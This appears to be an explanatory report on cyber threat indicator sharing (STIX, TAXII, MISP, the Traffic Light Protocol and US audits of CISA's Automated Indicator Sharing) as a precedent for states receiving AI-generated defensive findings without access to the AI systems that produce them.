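# Cyber threat indicator sharing as a precedent for giving states AI-generated defensive findings instead of AI tools

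## What is shared, how it travels, and what the AI proposal would copy

Cyber threat indicator sharing is the exchange of machine-readable signs of cyberattack between organisations to protect their networks. For example, a bank that finds malicious software calling a particular internet address can send that address to other banks, whose security tools then watch for it. Governments and companies have shared indicators for more than a decade, using common formats, shared software and public programmes.

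Indicator sharing is also a possible precedent for an international agreement on AI. Such an agreement might ask some states to give up developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and offer them protection in return. The states or companies that still ran such systems would use them to look for attacks and software flaws, and would pass on what they found. A state that accepted the offer would receive these defensive findings but have no access to the systems that produced them, an arrangement this report calls output-only sharing. A system that can find a flaw in a hospital's software can usually also help someone break into the hospital's network, so a producer may be willing to share the finding but not the system.

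Indicator sharing provides a long record for judging whether findings alone are worth much. Recipients usually get the address or file name without the sensors, staff and methods used to find it.

### Findings, a hosted service or the model

Instead of sharing only outputs, a provider could offer a hosted service or a deployable model, both of which give the recipient more. With a hosted service, the provider runs the AI system, and the recipient can query it or have it act on the recipient's behalf. With a deployable model, the recipient gets a copy to run on its own computers.

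| | What the recipient holds | What it can ask for | What it loses if supply stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-only sharing | The findings already delivered | Nothing, unless the producer agrees to take requests | All new findings |
| Hosted service | An account, and whatever answers it has saved | Anything the provider's rules allow, including checks of its own systems | The ability to ask, at once |
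| Deployable model | The trained model itself | Anything the model can do on the computers available | Updates and support; the model keeps running |

The middle column probably matters most. A tax office might run software that a local firm wrote twenty years ago. Under output-only sharing, nobody abroad will examine that software unless a producer happens to have a copy and a reason to look. With a hosted service, the tax office could submit the code for inspection, but it would have to show the code to the provider. With its own model, it could inspect the code privately.

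The last column also needs a qualification, because some findings stay useful much longer than others. A software fix that the state has already installed keeps working after the supply stops, but a list of malicious domains is of little use once the attackers have moved to new ones. A state cut off from its supplier would keep its protection against old flaws, but within days or weeks it would stop detecting new attacks.

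### What the findings are

An indicator is an observable sign of an attack, such as an IP address, a domain name or a file hash (a short string computed from a file's contents, which identifies that exact file). Recipients can use indicators with little effort, because a firewall or mail filter can load a list of them automatically every few minutes. Someone still has to decide beforehand what a match should trigger. Blocking a wrongly listed address cuts off its legitimate users, but only logging the match lets an attack continue until a person reads the log.

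A detection rule, or signature, is a pattern that a security tool matches against traffic, files or logs to spot an attack. A rule can describe behaviour, such as a text document opening a command line and then contacting an unfamiliar server, so it can catch an attack even after all its addresses have changed. Tools can also load rules automatically, but a rule has to suit the tool and the logs the recipient keeps. A careful recipient first tests a new rule on its own ordinary traffic to see how often the rule flags innocent activity.

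Alerts shift the work from machines to people. An alert is a notice of a suspicious match or a threat under way that someone must assess. That person has to find the affected computer, read its logs, and do triage, which means deciding whether the threat is real and whether to handle it before the others in the queue. They also need the authority to disconnect the computer. When a ministry receives a warning from abroad that its mail server is probably compromised, the warning's value depends on what the ministry's staff can do about it that evening.

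A vulnerability report describes a flaw in software and goes to those who can fix it. A security tool can load an indicator directly, but a vulnerability report requires someone to reproduce the flaw, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and release it. Every user then has to install the fix. Most public bodies run software written by foreign companies or volunteers, so a state that receives a report will often have to forward it to developers elsewhere before anyone is safer. Until the fix is out, the report is dangerous to hold because it also describes a way in. A leak during that time can cause an attack, whereas a leaked indicator tells attackers that someone has noticed them and prompts them to change address.

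None of these is much use without context, which tells the recipient what the finding signals, when someone saw it, how sure the source is, and what to do. *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023), a survey by Arazzi, Arikkat and colleagues, notes that one of the most popular definitions of threat intelligence includes context and "actionable advice" alongside the indicators. A plain list of addresses does not meet that definition.

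### One malicious domain, from discovery to blocking

In this invented example, attackers register the domain parcel-notice.example. At 06:00 UTC on 3 November 2026, they start sending hospital staff emails about a missed delivery, with an attached document that downloads malicious software from the domain. At 09:10, a producer abroad connects the emails to the domain. The producer could be an analyst at a security company or an AI system reading email logs; the later steps are the same either way.

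By 09:40 the producer has written an indicator in STIX, a standard language for describing threats, indicators and the links between them in machine-readable form. Under OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), the text that this industry standards body maintains, the indicator could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "id": "indicator--6f0c2a7e-3b1d-4c58-9a4e-2d7b8e51c903",
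  "created": "2026-11-03T09:40:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2026-11-03T09:40:00.000Z",
  "name": "Fake parcel-delivery domain",
  "pattern": "[domain-name:value = 'parcel-notice.example']",
  "pattern_type": "stix",
  "valid_from": "2026-11-03T06:00:00Z",
  "valid_until": "2026-11-17T06:00:00Z",
  "confidence": 85
}
```

The first five lines record the object's type, its STIX version, a unique identifier, and the times at which the producer created and last changed it. The `pattern` is what to look for, here any domain name equal to the one in quotation marks. The `pattern_type` is the language the pattern is written in. STIX has its own language, but a producer may instead use a rule written for Snort, a tool that inspects network traffic, or for YARA, which scans files. A STIX object can therefore carry either a simple indicator or a full detection rule.

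`valid_from` is the time from which a match means something, and OASIS requires it. `valid_until`, the time after which a match should no longer count, is optional, and an indicator without it has no end date. Leaving it out can do harm. *Decaying Indicators of Compromise* (2018), by Iklody, Wagener and colleagues, who develop the MISP sharing software, explains that attackers drop an IP address once enough defenders block it, and that the internet provider may then assign the address to an ordinary customer, who inherits the blocks.

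`confidence` is a number from 0 to 100 for how sure the producer is that the data are correct. It is also optional, and omitting it leaves the producer's confidence unspecified. The field that identifies the producer is optional too; the example leaves it out, which makes the source anonymous. A recipient deciding whether to block something would want to know who found it, how sure they are and when the finding goes stale, but a valid STIX indicator can lack all three. The sample indicator in the OASIS standard, a file hash for the Poison Ivy malware, has no end date or confidence value.

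STIX can carry far more than this. It is a graph, in which a relationship object can link the indicator to the malware it reveals, the malware to a campaign, and a recommended course of action back to the indicator. STIX is less suited to warning that a particular network is under attack than to sharing a list of domains, because OASIS describes its incident object as a stub, with a name and a description but no properties for the details. Only the original producer can withdraw an indicator, by marking it `revoked`, and the withdrawal is permanent. OASIS does not specify what a recipient's software should do when it receives a revocation, so the software may keep enforcing a mistaken block after the indicator has been withdrawn.

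At 09:45 the producer's server adds the indicator to a collection. TAXII is a protocol for sending STIX content between computers, and a collection, in OASIS's *TAXII Version 2.1* (2021), is a store of threat data that a server holds and clients can query. In the recipient state, the national CSIRT (computer security incident response team, the body that receives warnings for the country) polls the collection every hour. At 10:00 its client sends a request:

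```
GET /api1/collections/{collection-id}/objects/
    ?added_after=2026-11-03T09:00:00.000000Z&limit=100
Accept: application/taxii+json;version=2.1
```

This asks for up to 100 objects that the server has added since the previous poll. The reply, shortened, is:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
X-TAXII-Date-Added-Last: 2026-11-03T09:45:00.000000Z

{ "more": false,
  "objects": [ { "type": "indicator",
                 "name": "Fake parcel-delivery domain", ... } ] }
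```

The value `false` after `more` means nothing further is waiting, and the client can start its next request from the time in the header.

The client has to request new indicators from the server. OASIS planned a second service, channels, through which producers could push data to subscribers, but version 2.1 only reserves the keywords for it. Hourly polling therefore delays indicators by up to an hour, and by half an hour on average if they arrive at a steady rate. The server also returns the oldest additions first, so a recipient with a backlog has to work through old indicators before reaching the latest ones, unless it skips ahead. The `added_after` filter uses the time the server received an object, regardless of the dates in the object itself, so an indicator from September that a producer uploads in November arrives among the new ones.

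Permissions matter more for the AI offer. For each client, a collection has two yes-or-no settings, `can_read` and `can_write`. A client that can read but not write is like a state under output-only sharing, because it can receive what is in the collection but cannot add anything, including a report that an indicator was wrong. OASIS also allows a server to leave out objects that a client is not authorised to receive, so two states that poll the same collection at the same time can get different contents.

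An analyst at the CSIRT spends an hour or so checking the domain. At 11:15 she publishes it to the country's hospitals through MISP, open-source software with which communities of organisations share threat data peer to peer. MISP has a format of its own, and its basic unit, as Dulaunoy and Iklody set out in *MISP core format* (2025), is the event: a container for whatever belongs together, such as one incident or one report. Shortened again, the event might read:

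```
"Event": {
  "info": "Fake parcel-delivery mails to hospitals",
  "date": "2026-11-03",
  "threat_level_id": "2",
  "analysis": "1",
  "distribution": "4",
  "sharing_group_id": "12",
  "Attribute": [
    { "category": "Network activity", "type": "domain",
      "value": "parcel-notice.example",
      "to_ids": true, "distribution": "5" },
    { "category": "Payload delivery", "type": "email-subject",
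      "value": "Your parcel is waiting",
      "to_ids": false, "distribution": "5" }
  ]
}
```

Threat level 2 means medium, and analysis level 1 means the analysis is ongoing. Each attribute has a category, a type and a value. The `to_ids` setting shows whether a machine may act on an attribute or whether it is only there for people to read. The analyst has switched it on for the domain and off for the subject line, because real couriers send emails with the same subject line. She still includes the subject line because a hospital's help desk will want to know what the emails look like.

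The distribution level controls how far the event travels. At level 0, it stays within the analyst's own organisation. At level 1, it reaches everyone on the same MISP server. At level 2, it also reaches communities directly linked to that server, and at level 3, it reaches all linked communities, however many links away. The analyst has chosen level 4, which restricts the event to a named sharing group, here the hospitals. The 5 on each attribute means that the attribute follows the event's setting. Members who think an attribute is wrong can propose a change, which takes effect only if the event's creator accepts it.

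At 12:00 a hospital's DNS resolver, the server that turns domain names into addresses, loads its new block list. At 12:20 a clerk opens the attachment. The document tries to reach parcel-notice.example, but the resolver blocks the lookup and the attack stops. The hospital's detection tool then reports the match back to MISP. This report, called a sighting, shows the rest of the group that the indicator is in active use and that the attackers are targeting hospitals this week. A sighting can also record a false positive.

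In practice there is little of this return traffic. Iklody and colleagues found that one MISP community for the private sector, with 1,646 users from 845 organisations, held 1,048,405 attributes and 10,219 sightings in January 2018, or about one sighting for every hundred attributes. Thirty of the sightings were confirmed false positives. That small number doesn't prove the attributes were accurate, because only eight sources were sending sightings and nobody had reported anything either way about nearly all the attributes.

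### Who may act on a finding

The hospital could block the domain only because the CSIRT was allowed to pass it on. Security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a small set of labels that the sender attaches, to show how far information may be shared. A British government body created TLP in 1999, and FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, took over its standardisation in 2015, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. Organisations need common labels because their own rules for classifying information are not necessarily compatible, as Kopriva points out in *TLP 2.0 is here* (2022).

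The current version, FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, has four labels and one stricter variant. Applied to the example, they would have these effects:

| Marking | Who may receive the information | What the national CSIRT could do with the domain |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Publish it on its website |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | Send it to security teams across the country |
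| TLP:AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need to know | Send it to the hospitals under threat |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organisation only | Block it on the CSIRT's own network |
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only | Nothing that involves telling a colleague |

The hospital can get its block list if the information is marked AMBER, but not if it is marked AMBER+STRICT. AMBER allows sharing with clients, which FIRST defines as those who receive cybersecurity services from an organisation. For teams with national responsibility, the term also covers their stakeholders and constituents, so the hospital counts. Under AMBER+STRICT, the CSIRT can use the same domain to protect only its own computers. A recipient who needs to share more widely must get explicit permission from the source, which takes time even when the source agrees.

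Restrictive markings reduce the usefulness of vulnerability reports more than that of indicators, because the recipient of a report can seldom act on it alone. A national team that receives a report marked TLP:RED may not show it to the company whose engineers could write the fix. Producers do have reasons to restrict sharing. FIRST reserves RED for information that nobody can act on effectively without significant risk to privacy, reputation or operations. A producer of AI findings might also worry that a stream of reports would reveal what its system can do.

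Senders who use TLP trust recipients to follow it. FIRST wrote it for people reading messages and documents, and leaves its use in automated exchanges to whoever designs them. Dulaunoy and Iklody require the software itself to enforce a MISP distribution level, but the software can control only the copies that stay inside MISP. Once the hospital has loaded the domain into its resolver, anybody with access to the resolver can read it.

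### A hub, a piece of software and a membership body

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is a free hub for exchanging indicators that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run since 2016. US government auditors have examined its performance. To join, an organisation signs an agreement, sets up a client server and connects it to its security equipment. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), describes a central server that sends out indicators mainly from government agencies, including some drawn from classified sources, along with others that companies volunteer.

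MISP is peer-to-peer software that any group can install and run. Its servers exchange events by pushing them, pulling them, or letting an administrator pick them by hand, so an indicator can pass through several organisations before it reaches one that uses it. MISP's format is more a working convention than a formal standard, because the draft that Dulaunoy and Iklody submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, expired in May 2026 without being adopted.

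FIRST is a membership body for incident response teams around the world. It gives them common rules, such as TLP, and helps teams that would otherwise be strangers get to know each other, so that they find each other's warnings credible.

An output-only AI offer would copy the hub, with a few producers supplying many recipients and nearly all information flowing one way. MISP's developers set out to avoid this pattern. Iklody and colleagues write that each member can produce, improve and comment on information as well as consume it. They describe MISP's correlation feature, which shows members when others have met the same threat, as a major incentive to contribute. A state that has given up frontier AI could still contribute sightings from its own networks, which no foreign system can see, but only if the agreement's equivalent of `can_write` allows it.

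### Four tests

Four questions apply to anything that travels along these routes, whoever or whatever produced it.

Quality depends partly on precision and coverage. Precision is the share of matches or reports that are correct, and coverage is the share of real threats that a feed (a continuing stream of indicators from one source) contains. A feed containing only parcel-notice.example would have perfect precision but almost no coverage. Quality also depends on context, which no ratio measures. Users need different things, so one feed will not suit them all. Iklody and colleagues report that members who block traffic want no false positives, while those who study attackers want as many indicators as they can get, including false positives, which reveal something about how attackers and defenders respond to each other.

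Latency is the time between a threat's appearance and the moment a recipient can act on the shared information. For the invented domain it was six hours, from 06:00 to 12:00. The producer took three hours and forty minutes to find the domain and write the indicator. Upload, polling, the CSIRT's check and the hospital's own update took the other two hours and twenty minutes. A perfect AI system that spotted the domain the instant it went live would remove only the producer's delay. The CSIRT's check took an hour and a quarter, and skipping it would have sped up the block but reduced precision.

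Volume is how much arrives relative to how much the recipient can handle. The limit is mostly technical for indicators that tools load automatically, but for alerts and vulnerability reports it is staff time. If 600 alerts arrive a day and each takes ten minutes to assess, triage requires 100 hours of work a day. Five analysts working eight hours each supply 40 hours, which leaves 360 alerts unread. Unless something sorts the alerts first, the analysts cannot know which ones they are missing. A producer with a faster AI system can make this backlog worse.

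Ability to act covers everything the recipient must already have for a finding to change anything. In the example, the CSIRT had an analyst on duty, the indicator's marking let her pass the domain on, and the hospital had a resolver that could take a block list. A clinic that connects to the internet through an off-the-shelf router would have received the same indicator just as early, and its clerk would still have opened the document. Vulnerability reports require more, since someone must have both the skill to write a fix and the right to change the software, and the people who run it must then install the new version.

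## What models of indicators predict

Parts of the answer can be worked out from arithmetic and a few assumptions, without measuring a real feed. Engineers and economists have modelled how long an indicator stays useful, what an attacker can easily change, how often a detector raises false alarms, and why organisations withhold information. They mostly had human analysts in mind. Using AI to produce the indicators would invalidate some of their assumptions but not others.

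### How an indicator loses value with age

MISP's developers wanted software to drop old indicators without a person reviewing each one, so they gave every indicator a score that falls over time. Iklody and colleagues tried a straight line and an exponential curve, but neither let users set both the shape of the fall and the date on which it ends. They settled on this formula:

```
score = base_score × (1 − (t / τ)^(1/δ))
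```

- `base_score` is the starting value, from 0 to 100. It combines the recipient's confidence in the source with the labels that people have attached to the indicator. In an example from MISP's *Decaying of Indicators* (2019), one label worth 100 and another worth 75, with equal weights, give a base score of 87.5.
- `t` is the time since the last sighting.
- `τ` (tau) is the lifetime, after which the score is zero.
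- `δ` (delta) is the decay speed. Below 1, the score falls slowly at first and then steeply. Above 1, most of the loss comes early.

Take an indicator with a base score of 80 and a lifetime of 30 days. At 15 days, `t / τ` is 0.5, and the score depends heavily on the decay speed:

| Decay speed (δ) | Calculation at 15 days | Score at 15 days | Day on which the score falls to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
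| 0.5 | 80 × (1 − 0.5²) | 60 | 23.7 |
| 2 | 80 × (1 − √0.5) | 23 | 11.7 |

A recipient that enforces only indicators scoring above 30 would still be blocking the domain on day 15 under the slower decay, but would have stopped on day 12 under the faster one. When someone reports a new sighting of the domain, MISP resets the score to 80 and restarts the decay. With a sighting on day 10, the score on day 15 would be 78 under the slower decay and 47 under the faster one, so the recipient would still be blocking the domain in both cases.

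Someone has to choose the formula's lifetime and decay speed, and even its developers found this difficult. Mokaddem, Wagener and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms*, fitted the formula to 583,783 phishing links with 92.7 million sightings over a year. They set aside the long-lived links. Of the links that expired in the first week, half expired within three days and about 90% within five, so they chose a lifetime of five days. When they simulated a detection tool with limited room for rules, about 40% of the links that the formula removed were still in use.

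They also reported a decay speed of 1.3, although their equation gives about 0.74. At 1.3, a link's score after three days is 32 out of 100 instead of the intended 50. If they ran the simulation with that value, the error would explain some of the early removals. Iklody and colleagues made a similar error. They wanted an IP address to lose half its score in 48 hours, but with the value they give, it loses only about a tenth.

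Lifetimes also differ between attackers. SANS Institute's *Adversary-Aware IOC Retention* (2025) examined domains and file hashes from three state-linked hacking groups. Half of the domains used by APT29, a Russian group, lasted 40 days or less, while those of APT10, a Chinese group, lasted 591 days on average. The samples were small (30 domains for APT10), but a single lifetime setting for all domains would be wrong for at least one of the groups.

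The formula relies on the indicator's age because nobody has checked whether the domain still delivers malware. It treats the domain as probably still doing so for a while, and then as probably not. An AI producer could remove the need for this assumption by revisiting every listed domain each day and sending a renewal or a withdrawal. The recipient's software would have to apply the withdrawals, and the checks wouldn't work for a domain that responds only to its intended victims.

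Attackers can automate too, which would shorten the useful life of each domain. In the invented hospital example, the domain was blocked six hours after its first use. That delay is 5% of the life of a domain that lasts five days, but 75% for one that lasts eight hours. If attackers used a new domain for every victim, there would be no point in sharing domains.

### What an attacker can cheaply change

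In 2013 the security architect David Bianco created the Pyramid of Pain, which ranks indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change. His employer, Sqrrl, restated it in *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1* (2015). The table lists the pyramid's layers from the bottom up. The last column adds what a human or AI producer would probably need to write a rule at each layer.

| Layer | What the attacker must do to escape | What the producer needs |
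|---|---|---|
| File hashes | Recompile the program | One copy of the file |
| IP addresses | Move to another address | The malware, or traffic from it |
| Domain names | Register and host a new name | The malware, or traffic from it |
| Network and host artefacts, such as an odd web request or a telltale registry key | Change how the malware communicates or what it leaves behind | Several samples or logs to compare |
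| Tools | Find or write other software | The tool, and innocent software that resembles it |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Plan the attack differently | Logs of a whole attack, and a picture of normal activity |

Rules near the top last longer, but they also match more innocent activity. Paine (2023), in *Indicators of Compromise*, a guide from the Internet Engineering Task Force, says a good file hash produces effectively no false positives. A rule that detects a remote administration tool, however, will match both intruders and support staff. Whether a match is suspicious depends on who is using the tool and when, which a producer abroad doesn't know. Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024), in *Summiting the Pyramid*, therefore treat both accuracy and robustness as goals for a detection rule.

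In the SANS data, hashes outlasted domains for all three groups, which appears to contradict the pyramid's ranking of hashes below domains. APT10's hashes lasted 3,140 days on average. But the study measured a hash's life from the first to the last time anyone submitted the file to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning site, so a researcher who uploads an old sample extends it even if the attackers abandoned the file years ago. Attackers also may not change what they easily could, which is why Paine advises against discarding fragile indicators.

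An AI system could write rules for every layer up to tools if it had enough samples. At the lowest layers it would add little except volume, because ordinary software already extracts hashes and addresses. It would help more in the middle layers, where an analyst has to compare many pieces of malware to find a pattern that their writers forgot to vary. At the top layer, the main obstacle is access to evidence. As Sqrrl points out, defenders can recognise an attacker's methods only after working out what happened in an attack, and much of the evidence for that is in the victim's logs. A producer that never sees the recipient's logs can write good rules for methods it has seen elsewhere, but the recipient would still need trained staff to tune them.

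Analysts can get round this for some threats. Flubot, a strain of Android malware, uses an algorithm to generate 25,000 candidate domains a month, through which its operators can send it commands. Once analysts have rebuilt such an algorithm, they can run it to list the domains before the malware tries them. The producer does the difficult work near the top of the pyramid, but the resulting list is near the bottom, and any DNS resolver can load it. A small state could use such a list without an analyst who understands the algorithm. However, the lists can be long enough to slow detection tools, and Paine says that defenders sometimes use only part of one.

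AI production therefore weakens the assumption that rules near the top of the pyramid take a lot of work to write. AI also weakens the pyramid's assumption that attackers find it hard to replace their tools, since an attacker with a capable coding model could probably rewrite a tool in a day. Rules that recognise a particular tool would then become outdated almost as quickly as hashes. Rules about what every intruder has to do, such as obtaining a password and moving from one machine to another, should stay useful for longer.

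### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

Suppose that a ministry's network records 10 million events a day, 10 of them malicious. Its detection rules catch 90% of the malicious events and wrongly flag 0.01% of the innocent ones. Even with so few innocent events flagged, the rules produce about 1,000 false alerts a day and 9 true ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. At ten minutes per alert, assessing them all takes about 168 hours of work a day, or the full working day of 21 analysts.

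The next table changes one figure at a time:

| Case | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true | Hours of work a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 168 |
| Rules catch every attack | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 168 |
| Ten times as many attacks | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% | 182 |
| False positive rate a hundred times lower | 9 | 10 | 47% | 3.2 |

Better detection barely helps, but cutting the false positive rate a hundredfold turns an impossible workload into one analyst's morning. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the general argument in 2000 using Bayes' theorem:

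```
P(intrusion | alarm) =
        P(intrusion) × P(alarm | intrusion)
  ─────────────────────────────────────────────────
  P(intrusion) × P(alarm | intrusion)
    + P(no intrusion) × P(alarm | no intrusion)
```

The left side is the chance that an alarm is real. When intrusions are very rare, `P(no intrusion)` is close to 1, so the last term is much larger than the others unless the false alarm rate is tiny. Axelsson's example was a small office with a million log records a day, 20 of which came from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion but raised one false alarm per 100,000 records, only about 67% of its alarms would be real. Lowering its detection rate to 70% would reduce that only to 58%.

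Axelsson had weaker support for his view that operators would lose faith in a system well before half its alarms were false. He found no experiments on intrusion detection and relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships.

Recipients can reduce false alarms by alerting only when two signs appear together. If two rules each had the starting error rates and their errors were independent, an alert that required both would fire for about 8 of the 10 attacks and for one innocent event every ten days. Independence is a strong assumption, since one unusual but legitimate program can easily trigger both rules. Paine recommends combining indicators that are too broad on their own.

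An AI producer could test each rule against a large sample of ordinary traffic before release and discard those that raise too many false alarms. The false positive rate would then be low on the producer's traffic, but the recipient's traffic might differ. Axelsson suspected this problem in a set of tests run for the US Department of Defense, in which the attacks varied but the background traffic didn't. Detectors fitted to one network's traffic would perform better in such a test than on other networks. A ministry that runs unusual local software might find that a rule with one false alarm per million events on the producer's traffic has one per ten thousand on its own.

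Volume can also cancel out gains in precision. Suppose the producer sends 1,000 excellent rules that each wrongly flag one event in 10 million. On the ministry's network, each rule raises one false alarm a day. If the alarms don't overlap, the ministry is back to 1,000 a day. Human rule-writers seldom caused this problem because they couldn't write rules fast enough. The important limit for an AI producer is therefore on the total false alarms from all its rules.

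The figure of ten minutes per alert is also an assumption. An AI system could do much of the triage, and if that cut the time to one minute per alert, the starting workload would fall to 17 hours. But triage requires access to the logs, so a state with output-only sharing would have to use whatever AI it could run itself or send its logs abroad for someone else to assess.

### Who pays, and who reports back

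Economists have worried that organisations will take other people's information and give none. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms that each choose how much to spend on security. Firm 1 minimises

```
P(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁
```

Here `x₁` and `x₂` are the two firms' spending, `L₁` is what firm 1 loses in a breach, and `θ₂` is the fraction of firm 2's security knowledge that it passes on, from 0 to 1. `P` is the probability of a breach at firm 1. If firm 2 shares, `P` falls as either firm spends more.

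In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge replaces a dollar of the firm's own spending. If two firms would each spend 10 alone and each shares half of what it knows, each spends 6.67 and receives the equivalent of 3.33 from the other. Both are as secure as before, at two-thirds of the cost. In other versions, security can rise or fall. In one numerical example, a firm that receives help cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because it saves more than the added risk costs.

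This arrangement depends on someone enforcing the sharing. When Gordon and colleagues let each firm choose how much to share (`θ`), the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything. A firm that shares more enables its partner to spend less, which leaves the partner with less to share in return. Even with enforced sharing, the firms' combined position would improve if either spent a little more, because each ignores the benefit to the other when deciding how much to spend.

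Gordon and colleagues assume that a rival's breaches don't affect a firm's profits, whereas Gal-Or and Ghose, in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, include the effect of security on demand for what the firms sell. Laube (2017) surveyed the field in *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing* and found that many theorists assume sharing is beneficial, often without empirical support. The models are therefore more useful for showing which incentives to look for than for predicting how much sharing will happen.

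Under the AI offer, the recipient gives up frontier AI development in exchange for findings. The producer expects no indicators in return, so the recipient can't free ride by withholding them. Producers may also have selfish reasons to share findings. An article in E-International Relations applies public goods theory to cyber security among states and rates free riding as a modest risk. It treats weak defences as the greater problem because they harm other countries. Criminals can take over computers in a poorly defended state and use them for attacks abroad.

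Two incentive problems remain. The producer will still search mainly where its own losses would be large, and will neglect software like the tax office's in the earlier example unless the agreement requires otherwise. The recipient may also cut its own spending. In the simplest version of the model, a ministry that would spend 10 without the gift spends only 4 if the gift is worth 6 to it, which is efficient as long as the supply continues.

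The prediction of lower spending assumes that outside help makes a firm's own spending less valuable, or at least no more valuable. Gordon and colleagues call the opposite case unrealistic. Their assumption fits a small exchange of ready-made block lists, but AI production makes it doubtful. A thousand vulnerability reports are very valuable, but only to a state that has engineers, so each engineer becomes more valuable as the reports arrive. A sensible recipient would then hire more staff, if it could find them.

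If findings flow only one way, the producer also loses the recipient's feedback. Sightings restart an indicator's decay, and reports of false positives expose bad rules. In the phishing data, links had so many sightings that Mokaddem and colleagues could estimate when each one had expired. Without such reports, an AI producer would have to judge its findings by what happens on networks it can see, and its rules might improve for those networks while getting worse for the recipient's. The loss would be smaller if the recipient would never have reported anything, and the MISP community described earlier recorded only about one sighting for every hundred attributes. But detection tools can send sightings automatically, so an agreement could get most of this feedback with little effort if recipients were willing to reveal what was happening on their networks.

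### What the attacker learns

Defenders benefit from an indicator only by acting on it, and attackers can notice when they do. Attackers may attribute one hospital blocking a domain to chance, but if forty hospitals block it within the hour, the attackers can infer that the domain was on a shared list and will switch to another. Attackers can also read public block lists.

Private lists are safer, but they can still leak. Axelsson thought it impossible to keep the signatures in a commercial product from would-be intruders, and he expected the more skilled ones to then vary their methods. An offer to many states would face the same difficulty. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking a given rule, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with 10 recipients and 63% with 100.

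Producers respond by withholding information. In Paine's experience, people censor themselves more when the group is larger, when some members seem much less expert than they are, and when trust is weak. An agreement among dozens of states with very different abilities would probably meet all three conditions. Producers may also strip out context, which protects the source but leaves recipients unsure what to do when they find a match.

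The harm from a leak depends on the layer of the pyramid. Leaking a method of discovery does much more harm to defenders than leaking a hash, which the attackers could change at any time anyway. For example, defenders can recognise the control servers of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing a network's defences that criminals also use, by how the servers respond to certain requests. They can then download each server's configuration and extract more addresses from it. If the operators learned which responses identified their servers, they could change those responses, and defenders would lose this source of future addresses. A careful producer would therefore share the addresses but keep the recognition method secret. This would protect recipients for now, but they would regularly need new addresses, which only a producer with the method can supply.

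AI makes leaked rules easier to replace. If a system can write a new rule within minutes, the producer can risk sharing more widely, even with states it doesn't fully trust. But the producer first has to discover that the old rule has stopped working, which is hard to tell when a recipient reports nothing. The attackers may have left or changed their method, or the recipient may never have loaded the rule.

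Attackers who obtain a rule can also automate their response. Before they attack anyone, they can test their malware against the rule and have an AI system rewrite the code until the rule no longer matches. The producer could slow them down by sending new rules to its most trusted recipients first, but the other states would be unprotected in the meantime.

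## What auditors found in the US government's sharing programme

Models can indicate which problems to expect from shared findings, but not how serious those problems are in a working programme. There is a long public record of how serious they have been in Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). The legal basis for AIS is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, distinct from the agency CISA), which requires auditors to report on the government's sharing every two years. The auditors who examine AIS work for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the agency's parent department.

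CISA built AIS for two-way exchange, but in practice it has been closer to an output-only offer, with most participants only receiving indicators. DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) found that only 2 of 188 participants contributed anything in 2017, and 9 of 252 in 2018.

### How the auditors worked

Each audit covers two calendar years and appears well after they end. The 2020 audit covered 2017 and 2018. The auditors asked 44 participants for their views and heard from 17 (ten federal agencies and seven companies). They did not interview state, local or foreign participants, to limit the audit's scope. Foreign governments that receive a US feed are the closest match to states that would receive AI-generated findings, so the audit left out the views that would be most useful here.

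DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) covers 2019 and 2020, and its auditors interviewed only eight participants. They had data specialists check CISA's count of shared indicators, but the specialists could not verify it. CISA's staff had to ask a contractor to query their own database because the agency had dropped its reporting dashboard in 2018 for lack of staff. CISA then gave the auditors two system diagrams that showed the data going to different places.

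The 2024 audit, which covered 2021 and 2022, found that the obstacle was CISA's management. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the agency stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without explanation, and that the auditors tried many times to ask its senior executives why but never got an interview. CISA also couldn't tell them what AIS cost, only that it had spent $31 million in 2021 and $35 million in 2022 on information sharing as a whole, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*.

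The latest audit, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), covers 2023 and 2024 and has the least evidence from users. The auditors wrote to 135 participants and got 10 replies, all from private organisations. AIS had only 105 participants in 2024, so the mailing list probably included former participants or organisations that received the data indirectly.

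The auditors inspected 34 unclassified items, 17 from each year, to judge whether CISA had shared them promptly and adequately, and found no faults. CISA counted 11.3 million items over those two years. The auditors call the sample "random" in one place but say elsewhere that they selected it by judgment. If it was random, finding no faults is still compatible with about 8% of all items being late or inadequate, at the 95% confidence level. If the auditors chose the items by judgment, the result is weak evidence about the rest.

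### Why the yearly totals swing

DHS OIG's 2025 audit gives yearly item totals from CISA's data. Each item is either an indicator or a "defensive measure", such as a detection rule.

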